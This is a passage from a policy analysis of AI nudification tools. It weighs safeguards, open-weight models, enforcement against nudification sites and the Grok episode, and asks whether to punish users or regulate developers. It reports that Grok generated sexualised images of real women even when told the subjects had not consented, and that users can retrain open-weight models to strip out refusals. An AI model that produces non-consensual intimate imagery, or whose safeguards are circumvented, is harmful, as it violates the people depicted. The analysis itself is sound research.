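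| Training the model to refuse | Stop plain requests to undress a photograph | Stop requests whose purpose the model fails to recognise |
| Screening outputs | Block a finished image, however the user worded the request | Catch images that the screening software misjudges |
| Keeping records and detecting abuse | Stop repeat misuse by one account and help police to identify its owner | Stop a first image, or identify someone who gave false details |
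| Testing before release | Reveal weaknesses while the developer can still fix them | Reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to test |

None of these measures can detect whether the person pictured has consented, because a request to undress a photo looks much the same whether it shows the user or a colleague. A general tool can block all nude images of real people, including consensual ones, or it can require proof of identity and consent, which costs money and creates a sensitive database. For most general tools, a complete block is probably sensible because the lawful demand is small compared with the possible harm.

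Filtering the training data is the earliest safeguard, and one of the few that remain in effect wherever people run the model. It can also hinder lawful work, because a model trained on little nudity may be poor at medical illustration or figure drawing. And because a model can learn about bodies from many sorts of pictures, filtering lowers the quality of the intimate imagery it produces but doesn't guarantee that it can't produce any.

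Combining safeguards helps. Suppose, with invented figures, that refusal stops 90% of prohibited requests and output screening stops 90% of the images that result from the rest. If the two fail independently, only 1% of attempts succeed:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

In practice the filters may share weaknesses, so the true figure could be higher. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. Someone who makes 100 separate attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting at least one image (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the supplier suspends the account after five refusals, the chance falls to about 5%. Abuse detection is therefore an important addition to the filters, although a suspended user may open another account.

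Output screening also makes mistakes in the other direction. Imagine a service that would produce 10 million images a day, of which 10,000 are prohibited. Its screening software catches 95% of the prohibited images and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones:

prohibited images blocked = 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500

lawful images blocked = 9,990,000 × 0.01 = 99,900

More than nine in ten blocked images would be lawful, and 500 prohibited images would still get through every day. Stricter software would miss fewer prohibited images but block even more lawful ones. Under the EU's test, the supplier can argue that its safeguards are reasonable despite the 500 misses. If Minnesota's law makes a company liable for every image that gets through, the same supplier would break it daily. This difference could matter more to a company than the size of the penalty.

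Records help mainly when police are trying to identify a user after the event. But Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, writes that a typical service asks a new user only for an email address and provides the first few images free. A log containing a throwaway address may not identify anyone. Detailed logs also hold intimate material about victims, so a leak could harm them again.

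Testing whether a tool can produce child abuse material is legally difficult, because a tester who succeeds has produced something illegal. The EU regulation accommodates such testing where national law provides a defence for it. Testing for intimate images of adults is easier, because testers can use a picture of a person who does not exist.

### Why open-weight models escape later control

Most of these safeguards depend on the supplier running the system. When a company offers a model through its own website, every request passes through its computers, so the company can immediately suspend a customer, add a filter for all users or switch the service off.

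An open-weight model runs on users' own computers. The downloaded files do not include screening software that ran on the developer's servers. The model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but users who retrain it may weaken them, deliberately or by accident. If the developer later discovers a weakness and publishes a safer version, nobody has to install it. The developer has no real control after release, so filtering the training data and testing the model beforehand matter far more than for a hosted service.

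The EU's AI Act usually exempts free and open-source systems, but not if they fall under one of its bans. A developer who publishes a system that produces fake nudes as soon as someone installs it could therefore be liable. But if a user first has to make a "significant technical modification", the ban's condition for general tools is not met. The recitals add that any corrective measures should be reasonable given how the developer released the system. A law that went further would have to hold developers responsible for what strangers do with their files, or restrict open release, which would also affect the many people who use such models lawfully.

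The person who retrains a model for nudification and publishes it is a more natural target, since making these images is then the system's purpose. But the AI Act's definitions may create a gap. Supplying a system on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it is free. A hobbyist who shares an altered model with strangers and has no business connected with it could argue that he has not placed it on the market. The ban also applies to AI systems, which the act distinguishes from general-purpose models, so there may be disputes over whether it covers people who publish only a model's parameters. In *Targeted and Ignored*, a brief for the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly.

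### Finding and punishing suppliers

A developer duty needs detection and enforcement just as a misuse offence does, but misuse cases are more likely to fail at detection. Someone who fakes a picture at home can stay hidden, whereas a nudification site has to attract customers, so anyone can find it. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the ten most popular sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026, including over six million from the EU. A regulator can pursue ten sites far more easily than police can look for each visitor.

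Checking a site can also be quick. Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz found that most of the biggest sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban began (Mantzarlis, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). They had uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each of ten sites. Eight removed clothing from it, and six undressed the figure completely for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The only protection they found was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent. Two people could gather evidence against most of the market without a victim's complaint, a search warrant or access to anyone's phone.

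Identifying and reaching the operator is harder. Nine of the ten sites were still online that afternoon, and NewsIreland.EU reports that the one that seemed to have closed was governed by Estonian law. This single case is weak evidence that operators within reach of an EU regulator take the ban more seriously. The AI Act formally applies to foreign suppliers, but a fine does little to deter an anonymous operator with no office, staff or bank account in the EU. Shultz and colleagues write that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore.

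Large companies, such as the one that runs Grok, are by contrast easy to identify, and those with European business have a lot to lose. But it is difficult to prove that their safeguards are inadequate, because that takes technical skill and access to the system. The EU divides supervision accordingly. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose underlying general-purpose model comes from the same company or corporate group, as well as systems embedded in very large platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the others, including most small nudification apps. Some of these authorities are new to the work. Ireland, where several of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only five months before the ban began.

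People affected by a banned system can complain to these authorities or go to court themselves, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Victims can therefore act even if the police never find the person who made the image. They would still have to work out which tool was used, and the image may not show that.

When a regulator cannot reach a supplier, it can turn to the companies that connect the supplier with customers. On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were stopping the spread of nudification apps. It used the Digital Services Act, which could not regulate many of the apps but can still put pressure on the services that lead people to them. Shultz and colleagues would go further and require payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve.

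They also found a kind of business that a ban on AI systems may miss. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 50 of them, including 46 women, were depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Only eight had manipulated images of them online at the time. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool. These pages encourage visitors to abuse a named woman but don't generate images themselves, so their owners may not be supplying an AI system.

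The ban also does not cover exports. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export AI systems that are illegal to supply within the EU. A nudification business could in principle stay in the EU, block customers there and keep selling to everyone else.

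## Whether restricting the tools reduces the images

It is too early to judge the EU's and Minnesota's bans on nudification by their results, but earlier restrictions provide more evidence. In January 2026, X limited what Grok would do, and since 2024 prosecutors, regulators and technology companies have acted against nudification apps. As with the misuse offences, the questions are whether people made fewer images than they otherwise would have and how much of the activity moved elsewhere. A website going offline, like an arrest, is evidence of enforcement, but it does not show how many images people went on to make.

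### The substitution rate

Someone whom one tool refuses may give up or may try another. The substitution rate is the share of blocked attempts that people complete with a different tool:

substitution rate = blocked attempts completed elsewhere / all blocked attempts

images prevented = blocked attempts × (1 − substitution rate)

If a restriction blocks 1,000 attempts and people complete 300 of them elsewhere, the substitution rate is 30% and the restriction prevents 700 images. People who call a ban pointless because users will go to another site assume a rate close to 100%, while a company that counts every refused request as a prevented image assumes a rate of zero.

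### The surge on Grok

From spring 2025, people on X could edit a picture by tagging the @Grok account in a reply. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). On 31 December, Elon Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. The @Grok account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted over 4.4 million between then and 8 January, about fourteen times as many, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

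Many of the requests were to undress women or put them in bikinis. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain why Grok made this so easy. Previously, a person had to find a tool, upload a photograph, make the image and then post it. On X, a single public reply replaced all these steps, often beneath the woman's own picture.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised: Conger and colleagues at The New York Times, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, and the research group AI Forensics, in its report *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026).

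| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire such as underwear or bikinis, as judged by an AI model, with 100 images checked by hand | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Images of women that AI models classed as sexual, with some checked by hand | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
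| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | People in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million in 11 days |

A fourth count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, put the share at 85%, according to Fortune (2026). The estimates differ mainly because the groups looked for different things. The campaign group also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could make that estimate about 20% too high or too low.

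None of these totals is a count of synthetic intimate imagery. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center for Countering Digital Hate did not look at the prompts or original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some people were presumably editing pictures of themselves, and some of the women may have been wearing bikinis in the original photographs. Many of the edits, including most of the bikini pictures, would also fall outside the EU's new ban. Even so, if only a tenth of the lowest total were non-consensual images of real women, that would be 180,000 images in nine days, compared with the 43,000 videos MrDeepfakes held at its peak.

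### What happened after X restricted it

On 8 January, X limited image-making with the Grok account to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had already begun blocking sexualised requests to the account on 8 January, and extended the block to Grok's own app and website on 14 January.

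Sexualised images on the public account fell quickly. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that by 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of sampled images showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. If the account had kept posting as many images in total, the number of such images would have fallen by at least four fifths. The total also dropped, so the fall from the peak was probably larger. xAI's filters seem to have caused part of the fall, because a subscription fee alone would not have lowered the share of sexualised images so much unless people who wanted bikini pictures were much less willing to pay than everyone else.

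The filters did not block every sexualised image of a real person. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and found 50,041 in which Grok had made an image that was still retrievable. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received it. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Confirmed cases appeared throughout the period.

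The difference between that 3% and the earlier 53% does not measure the effect of the restrictions, because Bouchaud counted anyone in minimal attire, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues also have no figures from before the restrictions, and say they cannot tell whether the abuse was rising or falling.

Requests also became rarer. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found over 428,000 posts between November and 1 April that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most were posted between the end of December and 11 January, and the number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. The institute believed that Grok had stopped complying by then, but Fontana and colleagues confirmed cases from the same weeks that contradict this.

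Some of the decline would probably have happened anyway. The surge began with a joke by the site's owner and grew with the news coverage, and crazes like this fade. Requests more than halved between February and March, well after the main restrictions, perhaps because people were losing interest or had learned that most requests failed. No comparable platform kept the feature open, so there is no control group. Still, a fading craze seems unlikely to have cut the share of such images from half to under a tenth in two weeks. The restrictions very probably caused a large part of the fall on the public account.

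### Where the requests could have gone

The easiest alternative to X was Grok's own app and website. In late January, Conger and colleagues reported that both still made sexual content in private, despite what xAI told the Canadian regulator. AI Forensics found that images there could be far more explicit than those on X, including full nudity. Most of the user-made Grok content the group analysed in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews (2026), although this may include images of people who do not exist.

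The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters tested Grok after the restrictions, using clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They often told it that the person pictured had not agreed or would be humiliated. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month. A drop in the rate that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical prompts, but a user refused by three companies' tools can switch to a fourth that complies.

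X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner noted that the company had not given the starting number, and that xAI had supplied no figures for the app and website. In June the commissioner concluded that the companies had not yet shown that their safeguards worked. That month the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's site. However, researchers told WIRED that filters appeared to have reduced the number of images undressing real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

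Nobody has published a count of how many X users moved to nudification apps, and such a move would be hard to detect in ordinary traffic figures. At the peak, Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. The ten largest sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined received 161 million visits from December to February, or 1.8 million a day. If each of those Grok images had been replaced by one extra visit, traffic would have risen by about 11%. That rise would not be visible in a three-month total, but it could be in weekly figures for January.

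The start of the surge is better evidence about substitution than the end. Nudification apps had been cheap and easy to find for years before December 2025, yet hundreds of thousands of requests appeared only once Grok had become a public spectacle. Many of these people had apparently not cared enough to use an app before, so many probably did not look for one afterwards. An app is also a poor substitute for someone who wants to humiliate a woman in front of her followers, since he has to post the result himself. Both points suggest that the substitution rate for Grok's casual users was well below 100%, but we can't estimate it from them. The rate could be higher if some users developed a taste for making these images in January.

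### The market for nudification apps

Gibson and colleagues (2025) audited 20 websites that sell nudification, examining how the sites present themselves, what they offer and how they charge. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on 4chan, calls this the first systematic audit of such services. Many of the sites were aimed at pictures of women, and features went beyond undressing the person to placing them in sexual positions.

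The trade is now large, though nobody has measured its growth well. In 2023 the research company Graphika found that 34 providers drew 24 million unique visitors in a month. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 181 sites that drew 40.1 million a month. The 2026 list includes face-swapping sites and general image editors with weak safeguards. Both totals count a person once for each site they visit.

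Visit counts for the ten biggest sites are also hard to compare. Indicator recorded just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, up 4% in six months. The institute's ten sites averaged about 54 million visits a month that winter, and the ten that NewsIreland.EU reported on had 38 million in October 2026. Most of the apparent fivefold rise and later fall of almost a third may come from differences in which sites were counted. Only the 4% rise is based on the same publication's figures over time, and it came during a year of lawsuits and promised crackdowns.

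Sites typically give away between one and five images, then charge as little as ten cents each in bulk, or $10 to $20 for a monthly subscription. Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites for Indicator and concluded that the sites make millions, in what they believe is the first estimate of the market's turnover. They also found that the sites rely on ordinary technology companies. Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or delivery for 62 of the 85, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account.

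This dependence gives regulators other places to intervene. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the technologies involved, including training data, models, app stores, search engines, advertising, hosts and payment processors.

### Lawsuits and regulators

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024 and later added more. By February 2026 two defendants had settled and 11 sites had shut down "at least in California", Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026) in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. His office had earlier described ten sites as "offline or no longer accessible in California", which groups sites that closed with sites that only blocked users in California and may still have been available elsewhere.

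Australia has gone further with the largest services. In September 2025 its online safety regulator, eSafety, formally warned a British company that ran three of them, which together received about 100,000 Australian visits a month. The company then withdrew from the country, and eSafety predicted a "tangible impact" on the number of schoolchildren who become victims. In May 2026 the regulator ordered another service, with 50,000 visits a month, to check its users' ages within 14 days. That service and two associated ones blocked Australians instead.

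According to eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*, the seven most used services have now withdrawn or taken steps to comply. This is an achievement, since eSafety reached foreign companies that Australian police were unlikely to prosecute. A possible penalty of A$49.5 million presumably helped.

But a service can comply with these rules and still make fake nude images of people. The codes behind the May order require services to keep out under-18s. The three British-run services later returned under new owners with age checks, so an adult can again use them to fake a nude image of a colleague. The checks may still prevent a good deal of abuse, given how many known offenders are teenagers. Age checks at seven services would prevent less abuse if pupils moved to another service, and eSafety gives no figures for visits to other services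 or for cases in schools before and after.

Britain offers a rough comparison. Since July 2025, sites with pornographic content have had to verify that British users are adults. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue checked on 1 April 2026, 163 of its 181 sites were accessible from the UK, and only two of those had a proper age check. Another 61 asked users to click a button saying they were 18. A legal duty similar to Australia's had changed almost nothing at these sites, which suggests that the Australian withdrawals came from the regulator pursuing particular companies rather than from the rule alone.

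### App stores, advertising and payments

Apple and Google seem to have made nudification apps harder to find. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found them in both app stores using common search terms, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. The institute did not measure whether people switched to nudification websites, which need no app store.

Advertising bans have hardly been tested. Meta promised in June 2025 to crack down on advertisements for these tools but ran more than 25,000 of them that year, and Indicator found at least 4,431 that had appeared since 4 December. Some led to services that didn't deliver the promised nudes.

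Even a perfect ban on advertising these sites would have a limited direct effect. Display advertising and social media together accounted for only about 6% of visits to the ten largest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study. Unpaid search results accounted for 25% and links on other websites for 16%, while more than half of visitors went straight to the address. These figures understate advertising's effect, because someone who first saw a site in an advertisement and now types its address counts as a direct visitor. Removing the sites from search results would affect more visits, mainly those by people who had not yet settled on a tool.

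Payment companies could cut off the sites' income, but many operators have prepared for this. The institute followed payments on 28 sites and found that some apparent card payments passed through cryptocurrency companies, which makes it harder for banks to identify the seller. Other sites accepted an in-app currency that customers buy through Apple or Google. These arrangements suggest that earlier refusals by card companies hurt the businesses but did not close them. Someone who wants one picture can still get it from a site's free allowance, so a payment cut-off would prevent that image only if the lost income closed the business.

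### Models that users have already downloaded

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can run it without any of these companies. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell searched model-sharing sites for models that users had altered to reproduce a particular person's likeness. They found almost 35,000, mostly on Civitai, with just under 15 million downloads in total since November 2022. Of the more than 2,000 they analysed in detail, 96% depicted women, ranging from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. Based on their descriptions, many of the models appeared to be meant for making sexual images, although the sites' terms prohibited this.

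The total number of downloads could be higher than the number of images made, because one person may download many models, or far lower, because a single model can produce any number of images.

Civitai's removal of models of real people in May 2025 made new copies harder to get from the biggest source, but did not affect the 15 million already downloaded. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's data from the following winter include 467 posts, mostly on 4chan, that refer to a model-sharing site where users often exchanged links. So the trade in models continued in some form, but the posts are not enough to tell whether it shrank. After warnings from eSafety, Hugging Face, another large host, instead changed its terms to require people who upload models to limit the risk of child abuse material. How much this helps depends on how strictly the company enforces it.

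The ban may do most to protect people who are not famous. Models of celebrities are probably already saved on thousands of computers, but someone who wants a model of a classmate has to make it or find somebody who will. A newcomer deterred by that work can still use a nudification app, which needs only one photograph.

### Casual and committed users

Small obstacles should stop casual users more often than committed ones because, as Becker argued about punishment, a small extra burden changes the decisions only of people who were nearly indifferent. A man idly curious about a fake nude may give up if he has to create an account or pay $10. Someone who makes them every week already has an account, knows the alternatives and spreads the fee over hundreds of images. Obstacles also have an advantage over criminal penalties because they immediately affect everyone who tries to make an image,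 whereas very few offenders ever appear in court.

The best available data come from Fontana and colleagues, who found that 839 people had made the 1,526 confirmed requests on X. Of these people, 170 had made more than one request, and they accounted for 56.2% of the total. The nine most active accounted for a fifth. If a new obstacle stopped everyone who had made a single request but none of the repeat requesters, the number of people making requests would fall by 80%, but the number of requests would fall by only 44%.

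These figures are consistent with the theory but don't test it, because they cover only the users who remained after the restrictions, when making images already required a subscription. If the theory is right, repeat users should have made up a smaller share in early January, when anyone could take part, but nobody has published that comparison. The researchers also saw only a sample of conversations, so some people who appeared once may have made many other requests.

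Evidence from other settings supports the same conclusion. In Prichard's experiments, an extra page with a warning turned back mainly the less committed men. Closing several attack-for-hire services at the same time cut attacks for weeks, so the services that stayed open did not fully replace the closed ones, at least for a while.

A single substitution rate hides this difference, because it is an average weighted by how many attempts each group makes. Suppose, with invented rates, that casual users complete 10% of their blocked attempts elsewhere and repeat users 80%. With the shares of cases from X, the overall rate would be:

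0.44 × 10% + 0.56 × 80% ≈ 49%

The restriction would then prevent about half of the images it blocked. If repeat users made 90% of the images, as they may on specialist forums, the same two rates would mean that it prevented only about 27%. Restricting a mass-market product like Grok should therefore prevent a larger share of the blocked images than closing a site that mostly serves enthusiasts.

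None of the investigations above measured the substitution rate for synthetic intimate imagery. The Grok episode makes a rate near 100% implausible for casual users, and the persistence of the app market makes a rate near zero implausible overall, which leaves a very wide range. Australia's withdrawals could narrow it. Researchers could compare Australian visits to the blocked services and to their competitors before and after each withdrawal, using a country such as New Zealand to estimate what would have happened anyway:

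substitution rate ≈ unexpected rise in visits to other services / fall in visits to blocked services

If the first three services lost all 100,000 of their monthly visits and other services gained 30,000 more than expected, the estimate would be that 30% of the lost visits moved elsewhere. Visits are an imperfect stand-in for images, and the calculation would miss Australians who disguised their location or moved to private chats and downloaded models. But companies that track web traffic already sell most of the data it needs.

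## What the evidence implies for punishing misuse or regulating developers

Nobody has measured how many images the misuse offences prevent, or how many people go to another tool when one blocks their request. Legislators still have to choose whom to regulate, and they disagree both about the evidence and about whether a company should be responsible for what its customers do. A few scholars doubt that new crimes are the right response at all.

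### The case for punishing use

The fullest case for not regulating AI development comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so has a financial interest in the outcome. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who hurts another person with a hammer, but does not separately regulate how hammers are made. Lawmakers likewise did not regulate the internet's basic protocols, and instead held websites and users responsible for how they used them.

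Perault also argues that big companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while start-ups can't, so rules on development would leave consumers with fewer products. Such rules also don't change whether a person who shares an intimate image without consent faces punishment. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, from a16z, calls regulating development "a bank shot" because it targets the offender indirectly, through the developer of the tool.

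This is a good objection to broad duties on the most capable models, which would miss a nudification app running on an old model. It is much weaker against a rule requiring image services to refuse to undress strangers, because that rule targets the harm directly. The hammer comparison also fits a downloaded model better than a hosted one. A hammer maker is absent when someone swings the hammer, but the company behind a hosted tool receives every request and makes the picture on its own computers.

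Perault concedes that enforcement may need more money, technical training for prosecutors and better coordination between agencies. a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated* repeats that agencies should have the resources they need. The case for punishing misuse instead of regulating developers depends on these resources, because a government that leaves the tools unregulated and the police understaffed is not punishing misuse in practice.

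The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. The law firm Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* likens the second proposal to a liability shield. Unlike Section 230, the existing US rule that courts may not treat a platform as the publisher of its users' posts, the proposal would limit the penalties states can impose.

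The administration does support some duties on suppliers, however. In the same document, it praises the TAKE IT DOWN Act and calls on Congress to require AI services that minors are likely to use to include features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation. If suppliers can reasonably have that duty towards children, the objection to a similar duty towards adults must be about its cost or its effect on speech.

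Civil-liberties groups worry that liable companies will block lawful speech, as CDT (2012) warned about websites and internet providers. Masnick adds a comparison with Minnesota's older offence of sharing private sexual images. The state's highest court upheld that offence in 2020 because it covers only intentional sharing without consent and has seven exemptions, including ones for medical treatment, scientific research and matters of public interest.

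A misuse offence can be precise because a court examines a particular image after the event and can find out whether the woman depicted agreed and what the defendant knew. A tool has to accept or refuse a request before anyone has checked either. Punishing users therefore suppresses less lawful speech than restricting tools, but it happens only after the first victim has been harmed.

### The case for duties on the companies

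Minnesota banned nudification because it had concluded that "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough", according to Donovan Frank, the federal judge who at first let the ban stand. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, reports that Frank left the free-speech question for later, and an appeals court has since suspended the ban. Frank was therefore describing the state's reasoning and did not rule that the law was constitutional.

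Another argument is about fault. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers are professionals who owe their customers a duty of care, and may owe one to other people whom their products affect. A developer might reply that the user's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation. The paper would allow that defence only where the user got round the safeguards by sophisticated means, because otherwise a company could build weak safeguards and then blame the users who got past them. It also objects to developers who confidently predict large benefits from AI but claim that nobody could have predicted the harm. Suppliers of image tools would find that claim especially hard to make after years of news about fake nudes.

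A third, practical argument comes from *The Promise of Internet*, an article on making online intermediaries liable. It observes that the internet made intermediaries easier to identify, made it cheaper for them to monitor users, and made users harder to punish because they are anonymous. Each change makes it more likely that the intermediary can prevent harm most cheaply. All three apply to a hosted image tool, but hardly any apply to the developer of an open-weight model, who cannot monitor the model's users.

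People who accept a duty may still disagree about who should enforce it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that tort law, which lets victims sue for compensation, has a vital role. But it also argues that tort law is a poor way to make frontier developers police their customers under a standard of care that judges and juries would define.

Many proposals combine offences with duties at several points in the supply chain. English law already does this, and Shultz and colleagues would also include payment companies and web hosts. This approach doesn't rely on any single party to stop all misuse. But each company in the chain may add its own margin of caution and refuse more lawful customers than the law requires.

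### Doubts about criminal law itself

In *Addressing Deepfake Porn Doesn't Require New Criminal Laws*, Karaian, a criminologist at Carleton University in Canada, rejects the premise that sexual deepfakes are self-evidently a form of sexual violence. Karaian compares them to sexual fantasy, which needs nobody's permission, and cites a survey in which more than half of men and women had fantasised about sex with a celebrity. Other research suggests that many creators are hobbyists solving a technical puzzle. On this view, new offences would enlarge the prison system and restrict sexual expression, while criminal law has largely failed to prevent sexual violence. Victims could instead sue for invasion of privacy or emotional distress, or get an order to take the image down, and the law already covers harassment, extortion and images of children.

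The comparison with fantasy is most plausible when only the maker ever sees the image, and Australians, Britons and Americans in a survey also judged private use less harshly than distribution. But someone else can find, copy or steal even a private image. Once the maker posts it or sends it to the woman's colleagues, the comparison is of little use, because the image, unlike a fantasy, could lead to her losing her job.

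The civil alternatives also share the main weakness of the criminal offences, because a victim cannot sue an anonymous account. Even if she identifies the man, she has to find a lawyer, and the man may have no money to pay damages. In Australia, Antonio Rotondo disobeyed a civil court order to stop publishing. Karaian's worry about prison is stronger when the suspects are teenagers, as most are in South Korea, though a legislature can keep the offence and send young offenders to counselling.

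The free-expression objection to criminalisation also applies to imposing duties on developers. If making a sexual picture of a celebrity is legitimate expression, a filter that stops everyone from making one restricts that expression far more than an offence that police rarely enforce.

### From failed deterrence to developer duties

The fact that people still make these images where it is a crime does not show that punishing users fails, because nobody knows how many images there would be without the offences. The ten-country survey has the same flaw. The popular argument for regulating developers instead of punishing users relies on this inference. Even if the offences deter few people, the argument needs three more premises to reach its conclusion.

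One premise is that better enforcement could not fix the problem at an acceptable cost. The evidence gives some reason to doubt this. South Korean police have become better at finding suspects in reported cases, and Britain's advertisements against cyberattack-for-hire services seem to have worked. Neither result shows that enforcement can reduce fake nudes, but governments have hardly tried it. The premise is more convincing for images that only the maker knows about, because more detectives will not find them and searching everybody's phone would be intolerable.

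The argument also assumes that duties on developers would reduce the number of images even after people switch tools. The best evidence for this is that xAI's restrictions very probably removed most of the sexualised pictures from Grok's public account, but it is not known how many of those users went elsewhere. Duties on developers would almost certainly not reduce the number of images made with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

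Lastly, the burden on lawful users has to be tolerable. For a website that sells only fake nudes of strangers, it plainly is. For a general image tool, it depends on how the law treats honest mistakes. For open-weight models, it depends on whether developers can comply and still publish them.

Weak deterrence would not be enough to justify regulating developers instead of punishing misusers, and a developer duty can be justified without it. Even if criminal offences stopped half of all synthetic intimate images, a cheap safeguard that stopped half of the remainder would still be worth having. But a safeguard that everyone could avoid would be useless, even if the offences stopped no images at all.

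### Which remedy fits which failure

A law can seem not to deter for four different reasons, and only some of them favour restricting tools.

| Why people still offend | Remedy aimed at users | What a supplier could add |
|---|---|---|
| They do not know the law | Warnings and search advertising | State the law when refusing a request |
| Police do not find them | More investigators, faster data from abroad | Keep records and answer police requests |
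| Police find them, but few face punishment | Money for courts, simpler offences, realistic penalties for minors | Preserve evidence of what the user asked for |
| They expect punishment and go ahead anyway | Custody, confiscation, treatment | Block the image |

Blocking helps in every row because it works whatever the user believes. In the other rows it has serious alternatives besides imprisonment, but in the last row it has none. The evidence so far points mostly to ignorance and low detection. Cases like Rotondo's, in which someone knowingly defies a credible threat, rarely turn up, though researchers have not looked for them systematically.

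*Exploring Legal Approaches to Regulating Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography* (Williams, 2023) offers a remedy for the third failure. It argues that an offence must cover creation, must not require malice and must carry a prison sentence, and that a law lacking any of these would be ineffective. There is good reason not to require malice, since a defendant could otherwise claim that he made the picture out of admiration. But Williams called South Korea's 2020 law the "gold standard", and in its first four years prosecutors took only about 20 people a year to court under it. Part of the trouble was the need to prove an intention to distribute, but much of it was that police could not find suspects, which redefining the offence would not fix.

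Record-keeping duties deserve more attention than they get, because they make suppliers help identify misusers. In the invented example used earlier, 1,000 images led to 50 reports, 20 identified offenders and 10 convictions. If suppliers' records raised the chance of identifying the offender in a reported case from 40% to 60%, convictions would rise to 15. That is a useful gain, but it would not affect the 950 images that nobody reported.

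A duty to report would reach some of those. If suppliers told the police about a tenth of all images, regardless of whether a victim had complained, police would receive 145 reports instead of 50, allowing for a small overlap, and at the original rates would obtain 29 convictions. But a supplier able to recognise a prohibited image could usually block it, which is better for the woman in it. Reports about blocked attempts might still lead police to people who then try another tool, though the worst suppliers would report nobody. Reporting would also expose many innocent customers to investigation, because software cannot tell whether the person depicted consented.

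### When to set rules in advance

In an economic analysis, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983; journal version 1984) named four considerations for choosing between making people pay for harm afterwards and setting safety rules beforehand. The case for liability is stronger when private parties know more about the risk than the authorities do, and weaker when the party at fault could not pay for the harm or might escape being sued. Running costs also tend to favour liability, because courts are needed only when harm occurs.

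Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, made this exact. Let x be what a party spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm if one happens. Society wants the party to minimise:

x + p(x) × h

Under liability the party minimises something smaller:

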